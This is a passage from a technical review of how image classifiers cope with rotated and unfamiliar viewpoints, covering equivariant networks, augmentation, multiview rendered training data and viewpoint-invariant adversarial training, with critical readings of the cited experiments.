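EQ-VMamba has 10 million parameters and VMamba has 30 million, because the equivariant layers share weights across orientations. The two need about the same amount of arithmetic per image, so the comparison is fair on computation. EQ-VMamba still runs about 1.2 times slower because the equivariant operations add some overhead. A larger pair of networks gave a similar result, with 88.70% for the equivariant network (17 million parameters) and 88.32% for the ordinary one (50 million).

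Making only part of VMamba equivariant did not help. When Zhao and colleagues replaced only the paths along which it scans the image, accuracy barely changed in the small network (87.80% to 87.88%) and fell in the larger one (88.32% to 87.76%).

They also trained an ordinary network with orbit averaging, which runs the network on all four rotated copies of an image and averages the outputs. This takes four times the computation, so they halved the network's width to compensate. The averaged network scored 84.50%, against 88.58% for EQ-VMamba. Plain VMamba with full-circle augmentation scored higher than 84.50% at every angle in the table. A somewhat wider averaged network, with as many parameters as EQ-VMamba, reached 85.46% but needed about 40% more computation.

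The comparison puts averaging at a disadvantage, because much of the accuracy loss probably comes from the narrower network. In the larger pair, averaging with the same number of parameters came within about one percentage point of equivariance (87.66% against 88.70%). With enough compute to run a full-width network four times, averaging might do better still.

### Oblique angles

The table includes only angles at which the equivariant network's equivariance is guaranteed, which favours that network. Zhao and colleagues therefore also rotated the validation photographs in steps of 15 degrees. VMamba's accuracy dropped substantially. The accuracy of Spectral VMamba, an earlier design that discards the orientation of local features, held steady at multiples of 90 degrees but fell sharply between them. EQ-VMamba was more robust than either over the whole circle.

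No theorem guarantees this. A likely explanation is that the standard training recipe includes random rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. For VMamba, that covers only the 60-degree range centered on upright. EQ-VMamba's architecture extends the same coverage to the ranges centered on 90, 180 and 270 degrees, for a total of 240 of the 360 degrees. This leaves out the angles between 30 and 60 degrees and the corresponding ranges in the other three quadrants.

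Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, also tested random angles, using a family of small transformers equivariant to quarter turns or finer steps. They rotated and sometimes mirrored test images from three datasets and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. The label stayed the same 97% of the time for the equivariant networks and 85% for an ordinary transformer. This is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a network can give the same wrong label at every angle. Two of the three datasets, rotated digits and slices of breast tissue, have no upright position, so their training images already covered every angle.

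### Street scenes, aerial photographs and tissue

Zhao and colleagues found a much larger benefit on images that have no natural upright orientation. They tested semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. On four datasets of ordinary photographs, the smaller EQ-VMamba roughly matched VMamba, with differences between −0.6 and +0.8 points. On two aerial datasets it scored 3.1 and 6.3 points higher than VMamba, and on two medical datasets 4.2 and 3.4 points higher.

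Rotating the test images reversed the pattern. VMamba lost 24 points on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and 46 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, but less than one point on either aerial dataset. Aerial training photographs already show roads and roofs at every angle. EQ-VMamba's scores hardly changed on any of the four datasets.

To describe the difference between the datasets, Zhao and colleagues define a measure of label-layout asymmetry. For each class, they estimate a map of how often it appears at each position in the image, then calculate how much the map changes when they rotate the images. A dataset in which sky is usually at the top and road at the bottom has a high value. The measure ranges from 0.10 to 0.86 on the four sets of ordinary photographs and is at most 0.05 on the aerial and medical ones. The gains vary with the measure, but Zhao and colleagues describe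 it as an indicator rather than a cause.

Comparisons between the results for ordinary photographs and those for aerial and medical images call for caution, because the training also differed. For ordinary photographs, the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet-100 and then trained for 160,000 steps. For aerial and medical images, they started from scratch and trained for 15,000 steps. Equivariance should help most when a network has had little training, so some of the advantage on aerial images may come from the limited training rather than from the lack of a fixed upright orientation.

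Equivariance improves object recognition in photographs only a little when the test photographs are upright, but a lot when they are rotated. Results averaged over ordinary test images will therefore not show most of this benefit.

### An earlier comparison that found no advantage

Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took two small convolutional networks and built two variants of each, one with group convolutions and one with a Spatial Transformer, which learns to undo the rotation before the network classifies the image. They trained every version on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, once with upright images and once with images rotated by random angles between 0° and 360°.

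On MNIST, the ordinary networks trained on upright digits were around 55 points less accurate on rotated digits than on upright ones. Networks trained on rotated digits were nearly as accurate on rotated digits as the first group was on upright ones, and only one or two points less accurate than that group on upright digits. CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern with larger drops. Neither the group convolutions nor the Spatial Transformer noticeably improved on augmentation alone. Quiroga and colleagues conclude that the specialised networks still need augmentation, and that ordinary networks trained with it perform about as well and are simpler.

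One result fits the theory better. Among networks trained only on upright images, one group-convolution network scored about ten points higher on rotated images than the others. The Spatial Transformer gave no such improvement, which makes sense because training only on upright images doesn't teach the module to rotate its input.

Several differences could explain why Zhao and colleagues found a clear advantage and Quiroga and colleagues did not, and the choice of test angles is probably the most important. Quiroga and colleagues tested at random angles, where a network with quarter-turn equivariance has no exact guarantee, while the table above uses only right angles. The angles can't explain the whole difference, though, because EQ-VMamba also held up better at angles between the right angles.

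ImageNet-100 is also a harder task than MNIST. An augmented network already does so well on MNIST that there is little left to gain, whereas on ImageNet-100 it must distinguish 100 classes of full-size photographs after training on about 1,300 examples of each. Using part of its capacity to learn each pattern at many angles can therefore reduce its accuracy more on ImageNet-100.

Quiroga and colleagues also stopped training one of their CIFAR-10 networks at about 80% accuracy to save computation, although its original designers had reached 91%. They halved the parameters of the group-convolution networks to offset the extra response maps, and they used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training. A difference of two or three points could easily disappear in networks this far from their best accuracy. The experiment shows that augmentation fixes most of the problem with rotation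 on small, easy images, but it is weak evidence that equivariance adds nothing.

Results from Zaheer and colleagues suggest that small images alone don't remove the advantage. On a version of MNIST in which the digits are already rotated, their transformer scored 95.97% with only shift equivariance. With equivariance to turns of 45 degrees and the same number of parameters, it scored 98.03%, halving the errors. They also report 91.67% for an ordinary transformer with augmentation, but other changes to the architecture account for about two thirds of the gap between that and 98.03%, since the version without rotation equivariance already scored 95.97%.

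### Turning the picture back at test time

The Spatial Transformer is trained together with the classifier. Another form of canonicalisation avoids retraining the classifier by putting a separate orientation estimator in front of a pretrained one at test time. None of these experiments tests this approach, but the figures for VMamba show how accurate the estimator would have to be.

Suppose that photographs arrive equally often at each of the four right angles, and that the estimator identifies the angle correctly with probability $q$. When it succeeds, the classifier gets an upright photograph and scores 87.96%. When it fails, the photograph is still off by some right angle, and the classifier scores about 76.05% on average. The expected accuracy is then

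$$87.96\,q + 76.05\,(1 - q).$$

Full-circle augmentation scores 85.5% on the same mixture, so the estimator must be right about 79% of the time to match it. That seems easy enough for street scenes, where the sky shows which way is up, but it may be hard for a close-up of a spoon. The calculation also assumes that the estimator and the classifier fail independently, but they probably both tend to fail on the same unusual photographs. Even a perfect estimator would bring accuracy to only 87.96%, slightly below EQ-VMamba's.

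### Equivariant transformers on the full ImageNet

ImageNet-100 has about a tenth of ImageNet's data, so an advantage measured on it might vanish with more data. By 2026 several groups had trained equivariant transformers on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Zaheer and colleagues report the most striking difference. Their equivariant transformer, REViT, has 18 million parameters and reached 79.27% on the ordinary validation photographs. ViT-S, an ordinary transformer with 22 million parameters, reached 72.08% after training on rotated and mirrored images. Not all of the seven-point difference should be credited to equivariance, because REViT also contains convolutions, which ViT-S lacks. An equivariant convolutional network in the same comparison scored 77.37% with 11 million parameters.

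The baseline in *REViT* is also low. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got 78.23% from an ordinary ViT-S, and they list 79.90% for DeiT-S, a transformer of the same size with a better-tuned training recipe. Either the rotations lowered the *REViT* baseline's accuracy on upright photographs by about six points, or its training was weaker in other ways. Training the same network without rotations would have shown which.

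Fu and colleagues changed less between their two versions, rebuilding each component of a standard transformer to be equivariant but keeping the overall design. Rotation equivariance raised accuracy from 74.28% to 74.41% in their smallest transformer and from 80.99% to 82.07% in Swin-T, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. Their largest gain was 3.1 points, for the bigger ViT-B, but they label that version as equivariant to mirror reflections, so the gain is weak evidence about rotation. The ordinary ViT-B also scored lower than the much smaller ViT-S, which suggests that its training went badly.

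These scores are all on upright photographs. They show that building in rotation symmetry at this scale need not reduce clean accuracy and may raise it slightly, but they don't measure how much of the loss on turned photographs it prevents. For turns by right angles, accuracy is guaranteed to stay the same, apart from small numerical errors.

The older objection to these networks was that they are slow, and Zaheer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs runs more slowly than an ordinary transformer of similar size. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this slowdown. Its layers still perform a group convolution, but they calculate it in different coordinates, which eliminates most of the multiplications.

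Mirror reflection alone is enough to see how. Let a feature have the value $a$ for an image patch and $b$ for its mirror image, so that reflecting the patch swaps them. A linear layer that respects the swap must have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ q & p \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

which takes four multiplications. In terms of the sum $a + b$ and the difference $a - b$, the same layer just multiplies the sum by $p + q$ and the difference by $p - q$, which takes two. For the eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections, the same trick reduces 64 multiplications to 12, a saving of 5.33 times.

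Some parts of a transformer don't benefit, so the saving for a whole network is smaller. With ViT-H, a very large transformer, Nordström and colleagues cut the arithmetic by about 40% and matched the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet, using existing training recipes without retuning. The time saved depends on the hardware and is greatest for wide networks. One of their two designs keeps the savings but drops equivariance in its later layers, so it no longer guarantees that a rotated photograph gets the same label.

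### More data and more computation

If a network can learn a symmetry from enough examples, building that symmetry into its architecture should matter less with more training. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on simulated physics. It compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections of space. Both networks received the 3D shapes and recent positions of several rigid objects and predicted where the objects would be a moment later.

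When Brehmer and colleagues varied the amount of data, the equivariant network needed fewer examples than the ordinary network, unless the ordinary network was trained with augmentation and made enough passes through the data. When they varied the amount of computation instead, with practically unlimited data, the equivariant network performed better at every amount over a thousandfold range, by about the same factor throughout.

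They measured computation by the theoretical number of operations, but two networks with equal counts could differ by as much as ten times in training time. Their equivariant network used the hardware especially inefficiently, so its lead might shrink or disappear for someone who pays for computing by the hour.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) has a result even more favourable to equivariance, for networks that predict the forces between atoms. In both studies the error falls as a power of the computation $C$,

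$$\text{error} \approx A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

A smaller $A$ gives a constant-factor advantage, as in the rigid-body experiments, while a larger $\alpha$ gives an advantage that grows with computation. For example, a thousand times more computation divides the error by 4 if $\alpha = 0.2$ and by 8 if $\alpha = 0.3$ (both values are hypothetical). For force fields, $\alpha$ increased with the degree of equivariance, so the advantage grew with scale. The ordinary networks also needed augmentation to avoid overfitting when they trained on the same data many times.

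It is doubtful how far this carries over to photographs. The laws of physics have no preferred direction, and Brehmer and colleagues made the symmetry exact by rotating gravity along with the scene. In photographed scenes, gravity's direction is fixed, so the symmetry is not exact. The image results so far look more like a saving in parameters and arithmetic than a growing lead in accuracy, but none of the studies covered here measured a scaling curve on rotated photographs, where a lead would be easiest to see.

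### Turning the picture and turning the object

Every image experiment in this section rotates the whole picture. Full-circle augmentation recovers 77%, and equivariance brings full recovery at right angles, but these results don't carry over directly to an in-plane rotation of the object alone, which leaves the background upright.

None of the experiments uses photographs of an object taken from a new side. The simulated objects and molecules do turn in three dimensions, but those networks receive 3D coordinates and don't have to infer hidden surfaces. EQ-VMamba will give the same label to a photograph of a bus and to that photograph turned on its side, but even a perfect score on every test in this section would not show whether it recognises the bus from above.

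## Experiments that control which viewpoints a network sees in training

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of multiview training because nobody controlled which sides of each object they show. Most experiments therefore use 3D models. The experimenter renders each object from many viewpoints, trains the network on some of them, and tests it on the rest. If the number of training images stays fixed while the range of viewpoints grows, any improvement comes from the variety of views rather than the amount of data.

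The difficulty of the test depends on which views the experimenter leaves out of training. A network may have to recognise a bus from behind after training on front and side views of the same bus. The task is harder if the only rear views in training are of cars, and harder still if there are no rear views.

### Widening the range of camera angles

Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, took 1,544 objects in 32 categories from Objaverse, a public library of 3D models, and placed each in four virtual scenes. They rendered four training sets, each with a different range of camera angles. Every set had 30 images of each object in each scene, or about 185,000 images per set. They trained a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) from scratch on each set, then tested the networks on views outside the three narrower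 ranges.

| Training set | Range of the two camera angles | Accuracy on views outside the narrower ranges | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One direction | 15.6% | – |
| Extra restricted | 108° and 72° | 28.9% | 16% |
| Restricted | 216° and 108° | 62.2% | 56% |
| Full | 360° and 180° | 90.3% | 89% |

The reference for the last column is the 99.3% that the fixed-view network scored on new images from its own camera direction.

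The last row isn't comparable with the others because the full training set includes every direction. As Luo and Müller acknowledge, that network has no truly unfamiliar views. Its 90.3% shows that a network can learn to recognise objects from all sides when it trains on views from all sides, but doesn't measure extrapolation. The network scored 93.0% on test images from the whole range, so the views in this test are probably a little harder than average.

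The restricted set is better evidence of extrapolation. It covers 36% of the full range of angles, and the network was still right on 62.2% of the pictures from outside that 36%. But some of those pictures must come from just beyond the edge of the restricted range, and Luo and Müller don't report how accuracy falls with distance from that edge.

The test images also appear to show the same 1,544 objects as the training images, so the networks had to recognise known objects from new sides, which is easier than recognising new objects from new sides. This also explains the 99.3%, because with a fixed direction and only a slight shift of the camera, the 30 pictures of an object in one scene are nearly copies of one another, and so are the test pictures. The fall from 99.3% to 93.0% doesn't show how much full coverage lowers accuracy, because the two figures come from different test sets. A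 fair comparison would use the full-range network's score on the fixed view.

Luo and Müller also claim that diverse viewpoints make a network more robust to blur and other image corruptions, but their figures suggest that the full-range network was better only at handling unfamiliar views. On mildly corrupted images from those views, it scored 34.4% and the fixed-view network 7.6%, but the fixed-view network scored only 15.6% even without corruption. On familiar views, corruption cut the fixed-view network's accuracy from 99.3% to 62.7% and the full-range network's from 93.0% to 37.1%.

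### How many objects have to vary

Rendering or photographing every object from every side takes a lot of work, so it matters whether training on many views of some objects helps a network recognize others. In an early test, Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on unusual poses of their 30 objects. On random poses of those objects, the error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects kept out of this training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Thirty objects are very few to learn from, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer with more objects.

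In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered about 7 million images of 2,700 objects (50 in each of 54 classes) against photographic backgrounds. They varied the object's pose, position and size, the background, and the colour of the light, and gave each factor a default value. They fine-tuned eleven networks already trained on large image collections, which means they continued the training on the new images.

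After fine-tuning on default values only, the networks averaged 82.7% on new objects in the default pose and 32.7% when the pose varied. This 50-point drop was the largest for any factor. Changing the background lowered the average by 22 points, and changing the size lowered it by 20.

Ibrahim and colleagues then rendered some of the training objects in many poses and left the rest in the default pose. They again tested the networks on new objects. The table averages the eleven networks' individual scores.

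| Training objects with varied poses | Accuracy, default pose | Accuracy, varied poses | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 32.7% | – |
| 5% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 6% |
| 25% | 82.7% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 81.1% | 63.8% | 62% |
| 75% | 79.6% | 66.9% | 68% |
| 95% | 72.8% | 68.7% | 72% |

Showing a quarter of the objects in many poses closes half of the gap. Raising that share from 25% to 95% adds only 11 points. So pose tolerance carries over to new objects, at least when the training set shows a fair number of other objects from the same class in many poses.

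In the bottom row the two accuracies are only 4 points apart, but 10 of the 46 points by which the gap narrowed come from lower accuracy in the default pose. That loss is uncertain. Nearly all of the default-pose scores are exact multiples of 1/54, which suggests that the test had about one default-pose picture per class, so a single picture could change a network's score by almost two points.

Varying 5% of the objects hardly changed accuracy on varied poses, but for position and lighting colour it widened gaps of a few points to nearly 40. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the widening to overfitting. In a separate experiment, they varied every training object, but only in a share of its images. A large pose gap also remained there when half of the images varied.

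Getting the full benefit of varied training poses requires fine-tuning the whole network. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained only a new final layer, accuracy on varied poses rose from 30.2% when no training objects varied in pose to 55.0% when 95% of them did, compared with 68.7% with fine-tuning.

### When only some classes vary

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues picked 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied the pose of half the objects in each. The other 27 classes appeared only in the default pose. When tested on varied poses, the fine-tuned networks scored 60 points lower on these classes than on the first 27.

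Ibrahim and colleagues compare gaps of this kind with the drops they measured without any variation, and conclude that networks generalise even worse when only some classes vary. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 60-point gap includes any gain in the varied classes. But the conclusion is probably right. If the unvaried classes had kept the 32.7% from the first table row, the varied classes would have needed to score 93% to produce that gap, and the networks reached only 64% when half of the objects in every class varied.

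A likely reason is that the network uses the odd pose itself as a clue to the category. If only 27 categories, such as buses and chairs, appear tilted in training, then guessing one of those 27 for any tilted object lowers the training loss. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found direct signs of this shortcut. They trained networks on images in which only some categories appeared in a transformed version, such as blurred or rotated. When very few categories did, the networks classified transformed images of those categories with close to 100% accuracy, but mostly mislabeled transformed images of other categories as one of those few.

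The shortcut becomes less useful as more categories vary, and transfer improved in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments. Tolerance to blur carried over well, but tolerance to rotations of 90 or 180 degrees, which they tested on photographs of faces, improved by only a few percent for people whose pictures had always been upright in training. They suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges parts of the image over long distances, whereas blur acts locally.

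Ibrahim and colleagues found that the gap was smaller for classes very similar to one that had varied in training, larger for the most dissimilar classes, and about the same for all the classes in between. They measured similarity with word embeddings, which score two words as similar when people use them in similar contexts. This is only a rough proxy for looking alike. For example, a cup and a saucer score as similar, but knowing what a saucer looks like on its edge is little help with a cup. In the kernel theory of learning symmetries, visual similarity is the deciding factor, so a visual measure might have shown a clearer trend.

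### Withheld pairs of class and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, spread the variation more evenly. They arranged their images in a grid with a row for each class and a column for each viewpoint. If there are $C$ classes and $V$ viewpoints, and the training set covers $n$ of the cells, its diversity is

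$$\frac{n}{C \times V}.$$

Every class and every viewpoint appears in training, but some combinations of the two don't. The network might train on one car model from the front and another from the side, and then have to recognise the first model from the side. Because every viewpoint occurs with several classes, an unusual angle is a weaker clue to the class.

One of Madan and colleagues' datasets consists of realistic renderings of five car models in city streets, seen from five directions between the front and the side. Of the 25 combinations of model and direction, they reserved five for testing, chosen so that each model and each direction appeared once. They drew the training images from more and more of the other 20 combinations while keeping the total at 3,400 images. The other main dataset contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions.

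On both datasets, greater diversity raised accuracy substantially on the withheld pairs and lowered it somewhat on new images of pairs seen in training. The main measure combines accuracy in naming the object with accuracy in naming the viewpoint. Accuracy in naming the object alone didn't rise with every increase in diversity.

Madan and colleagues tested whether a fuller grid helps only because it contains views closer to the withheld ones, which would let the network interpolate. They started with the cells nearest to each withheld pair and then added more and more distant ones, and accuracy on the withheld pairs still rose. More diverse training on views between the front and the side of the cars also improved performance on views between the side and the back, which were absent from the grid altogether. These two results are the best evidence here that networks learn something from varied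 views beyond the views themselves. But the objects were five cars of broadly the same shape, so the networks could reuse nearly everything they had learned about one car's side on another's.

Asking the network for the viewpoint as well as the object might seem a good way to teach it about pose. In fact it hurt. A single network that did both jobs was much less accurate on withheld pairs than two separate networks, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons. Madan and colleagues explain this through individual neurons. For a neuron that responds most to a particular class, they define selectivity $S$ and invariance $I$ as

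$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}),$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the neuron's average response to its preferred class, $\bar{a}$ is its average response to the other classes, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest responses to the preferred class over all viewpoints. Responses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{SI}$. A neuron whose response to a Ford stays between 0.8 and 1 with an average of 0.9, and whose average response to other cars is 0.1, scores 0.8. If its response to the Ford swings between 0.2 and 1 with an average of 0.6, the score drops to 0.38.

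Scores, much like accuracy on withheld pairs, were higher in separate networks and rose with diversity. A neuron that has to help predict viewpoint can't be invariant to it, which would explain why sharing a network lowered accuracy. Madan and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

Madan and colleagues also tested two equivariant architectures on rotated digits. Building symmetry into these networks didn't remove the need for varied training data. Both did better on combinations of digit and angle withheld from training when the training set included more of the other combinations.

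### Which new orientations networks reach

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy separately across the whole space of orientations, which shows differences between unfamiliar views that an average would hide. In the main version of the experiment, a network learned to tell 50 model planes apart. During training it saw between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the rest only in a narrow band, for example with the nose pointing down, free to turn about one axis but almost fixed about the other two. The training set always had 4,000 images of each plane. The network then had to identify the restricted planes in orientations outside their band.

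The networks succeeded on small turns away from the training band, in-plane rotations of it, and views with nearly the same silhouette, such as a plane from behind after training on it from the front. Everywhere else, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing. Accuracy would fall below chance if the networks used the shortcut that Zaidi and colleagues found and mistook a restricted plane in an unfamiliar orientation for one of the planes they had seen from all sides.

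Cooper and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Any turn from one orientation to another is a rotation by some angle $\phi$ about some axis $e$. Let $c$ be the direction of the camera's line of sight, with both $e$ and $c$ of length 1. For a single training orientation, the closeness of a new orientation and the degree to which the turn is in-plane are

$$A = 1 - \frac{\phi}{\pi}, \qquad E = |c \cdot e|.$$

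When the training orientations span a band, each measure takes its largest value over the band. If an airplane turns 90 degrees about the line of sight, $A = 0.5$ and $E = 1$. If it tips 90 degrees towards the camera, $A$ is still 0.5 but $E = 0$. The networks tended to succeed on the first kind of rotation and fail on the second, though both are 90 degrees.

A weighted combination of these measures, with matching terms for silhouettes, correlated above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy across orientations. Cooper and colleagues chose the weights to maximise that correlation, so it shows how well the formula fits these results more than how well it would predict new ones. But the pattern held for cars and angular block figures, and in four architectures, including a transformer.

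Training on more airplanes shown in every orientation improved accuracy, mostly on in-plane rotations. Training on airplanes seen from all sides even improved accuracy on block figures, which are very different objects and which the network had seen only in a narrow band of orientations. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet changed the results little.

That result seems to conflict with the face experiment, where tolerance to rotation hardly transferred. The spacing of the angles may explain the difference. The planes turned through every angle in small steps, whereas the faces jumped by 90 or 180 degrees, and the kernel theory predicts that closely spaced angles are easier. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

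Cooper and colleagues' explanation is that neurons in the network respond to parts, such as an engine or a tail fin. A network trained on some planes from all sides develops neurons that respond to a tail fin at many angles. These neurons help it recognize other planes with similar fins, even at angles missing from those planes' training images. In support of this, they found that neurons that responded steadily across orientations for planes seen from all sides tended to do the same for planes seen from only some. Steadier responses also went with higher accuracy. They didn't intervene on the neurons to test the explanation.

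The explanation doesn't show why the network fails to improve on turns in depth too, since it saw tail fins from every side on the fully seen planes. Cooper and colleagues suspect that self-occlusion is the cause. As an object turns in depth, some of its parts hide others, and the network may lose the features it relied on.

Randomly rotating the training images raised accuracy in the orientations to which the networks could already partly generalize. The tolerance that transferred between objects was therefore mostly to in-plane rotation, which rotation augmentation provides far more easily than multiview data do. Tolerance to rotation in depth, which multiview data are meant to provide, was largely limited to objects the network had seen from the relevant sides.

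### A general rule or more views

The networks in these experiments recognised views close to those in the training set, and new objects that looked like the ones they had seen from many sides. This is much less than a general rule for how objects look when they turn, which a network could learn from planes and apply to any new object after one good view. Madan and colleagues' results on cars seem to conflict with Cooper and colleagues' results on planes, but the cars were tested over a quarter circle and the planes over every possible orientation. A network can do well on the car test with a modest amount of transfer between similar shapes.

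Longer training might narrow the difference. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of grid and found that accuracy on withheld pairs often kept rising slowly after accuracy on familiar pairs levelled off. Continuing to train, adjusting one setting of the network's normalisation layers, and penalising differences between its responses to images of the same class each raised accuracy on withheld pairs, in some cases by more than 20 points. Luo and Müller stopped after 30 passes through the data, so their figures for unfamiliar views may be somewhat low. Cooper and colleagues trained for at least 100 passes, until accuracy in new orientations had stopped improving, and their networks still failed on turns in depth.

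The practical advice for choosing training data is to spread the views over many objects in every class that matters. In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, varying the viewpoint for a quarter of the training objects, spread across all the classes, closed half of the gap. Varying it for half of the objects in only half of the classes did not help the other classes and probably hurt them.

### From renderings to photographs

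The basic pattern also appears in camera images of real objects, so it isn't an artefact of computer graphics. In Madan and colleagues' turntable experiment with toy vehicles, the networks did better on withheld pairs as the training set covered more of the grid. Sakai and colleagues found large drops on the same toys when the training set covered only a third of the pairs.

The size of the effect is less certain outside these experiments. Madan and colleagues added training images until accuracy on withheld pairs stopped improving, which took 3,400 images for the rendered cars and 70,000 for the toy photographs. Luo and Müller used the same four scenes for training and testing and kept the object near the centre. A photograph of a kitchen contains clutter, partly hidden objects and a different teapot from the one in the training set. The 89% and 72% in the tables above are therefore best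 read as what viewpoint coverage can achieve when few other things make recognition difficult.

All of these experiments also train and test on the same kind of image. Improving a classifier for photographs would require adding rendered views to the training photographs, and the network could then learn to treat renderings and photographs as separate kinds of picture, much as it treated tilted objects as a separate group of classes.

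## Adding rendered and synthesised views to training on photographs

Adding rendered views to training photographs works if a network can learn from a few rendered sofas what the back of a sofa looks like and then recognise the back of a different sofa in a photograph.

In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on a mix of photographs and renderings of their 30 traffic objects in unusual poses, with one object for each of 30 ImageNet classes. The network learned to recognise those objects but still failed on most poses of new objects from the same classes. Its mistakes on the new objects did become somewhat less confident, as the share of pictures it got wrong with a probability above 0.7 fell from 48.2% to 33.3%. A network with only one bus to learn from can memorise how that bus looks from every side without learning what it has in common with other buses.

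### How viewpoint-invariant adversarial training works

Ruan and colleagues used many more objects for their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). They collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and kept one object per class for testing. Training solves

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big].$$

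The part after the sum is the search that Dong and colleagues used to fool a fixed classifier. Its two terms are the loss on rendered pictures of object $i$ and the bonus for a spread of viewpoints. VIAT adds the sum over the $N$ training objects and the minimum over $W$, the classifier's weights. For each object, the inner maximisation finds a distribution $p_i$ of viewpoints at which the current classifier does badly. The outer minimisation changes the weights to reduce the loss at those viewpoints. The classifier may then do worst at other viewpoints, so the search has to continue during training. Augmentation with random views uses the same formula but fixes every $p_i$ in advance instead of maximising over it.

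Each object first needs a renderer, so Ruan and colleagues fitted Instant-NGP, a fast version of the neural radiance field, to pictures of it taken from known positions. Because this step needs only pictures, the method could also use real objects photographed from many sides.

The older search allowed each object one cluster of bad viewpoints. The new one, called GMVFool, allows $K$ clusters, so it can describe a classifier that fails on a sofa from behind and from above but not in between:

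$$v = a\tanh(u)+b,\qquad u\sim\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2 I).$$

Cluster $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\sigma_k$ and weight $\omega_k$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the constants $a$ and $b$ keep every viewpoint within the permitted range. The angle around the object runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so its constants are $a = 180$ and $b = 0$. With these values, $u = 0.5$ gives about 83 degrees.

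To improve the clusters, the program samples 100 viewpoints, renders the object from each, and measures the classifier's loss. It then shifts the clusters towards the samples with the highest loss. A search with five clusters found viewpoints that ResNet-50 misclassified 91.6% of the time. This rate was about the same as the older search's, but the viewpoints were much more varied.

The new search is also fast enough to use in training. In the longer version of their paper, Ruan and colleagues report that it takes three minutes per object on one graphics processor, while the older search took eight hours. For the 900 training objects, that is 45 hours instead of 300 days.

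Repeating the full search after every pass through the data would still have taken too much computation, so they ran it once for all objects. In each later pass, they updated the clusters of one randomly chosen object per class. About half the time, they rendered an object from viewpoints found for another object in its class, because objects of the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints. This sharing kept the training views varied. Without it, the clusters narrowed late in training and the results got worse.

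VIAT starts with a network already trained on photographs of the 100 classes. Ruan and colleagues trained that network for 60 more passes on one rendering for every 32 ImageNet photographs.

### Results on rendered views

They compared VIAT with two simpler kinds of augmentation, one using the views from which people usually photograph each class and the other using random views. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet subset and on viewpoints found by GMVFool. The last column uses the untreated network's score on the ImageNet subset as the reference.

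| Network | Renderings added | ImageNet subset | Searched viewpoints | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 85.60% | 8.98% | – |
| ResNet-50 | Usual views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 66% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 92.88% | 29.10% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Usual views | 92.78% | 46.48% | 27% |
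| ViT-B/16 | Random views | 92.78% | 67.34% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16 | VIAT | 92.56% | 83.13% | 85% |

VIAT closes about two thirds of the gap for ResNet-50, twice as much as random views do. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes. A difference of 0.10 points corresponds to about five of the 5,000 validation photographs in these classes.

The row for usual views serves as a control. That network was trained on renderings, few of them from odd angles, and still gained about 10 points. So about a fifth of ResNet-50's 51-point gain probably comes from familiarity with renderings, and most of the rest from the choice of viewpoints. For ViT-B/16, familiarity could explain almost a third of the gain.

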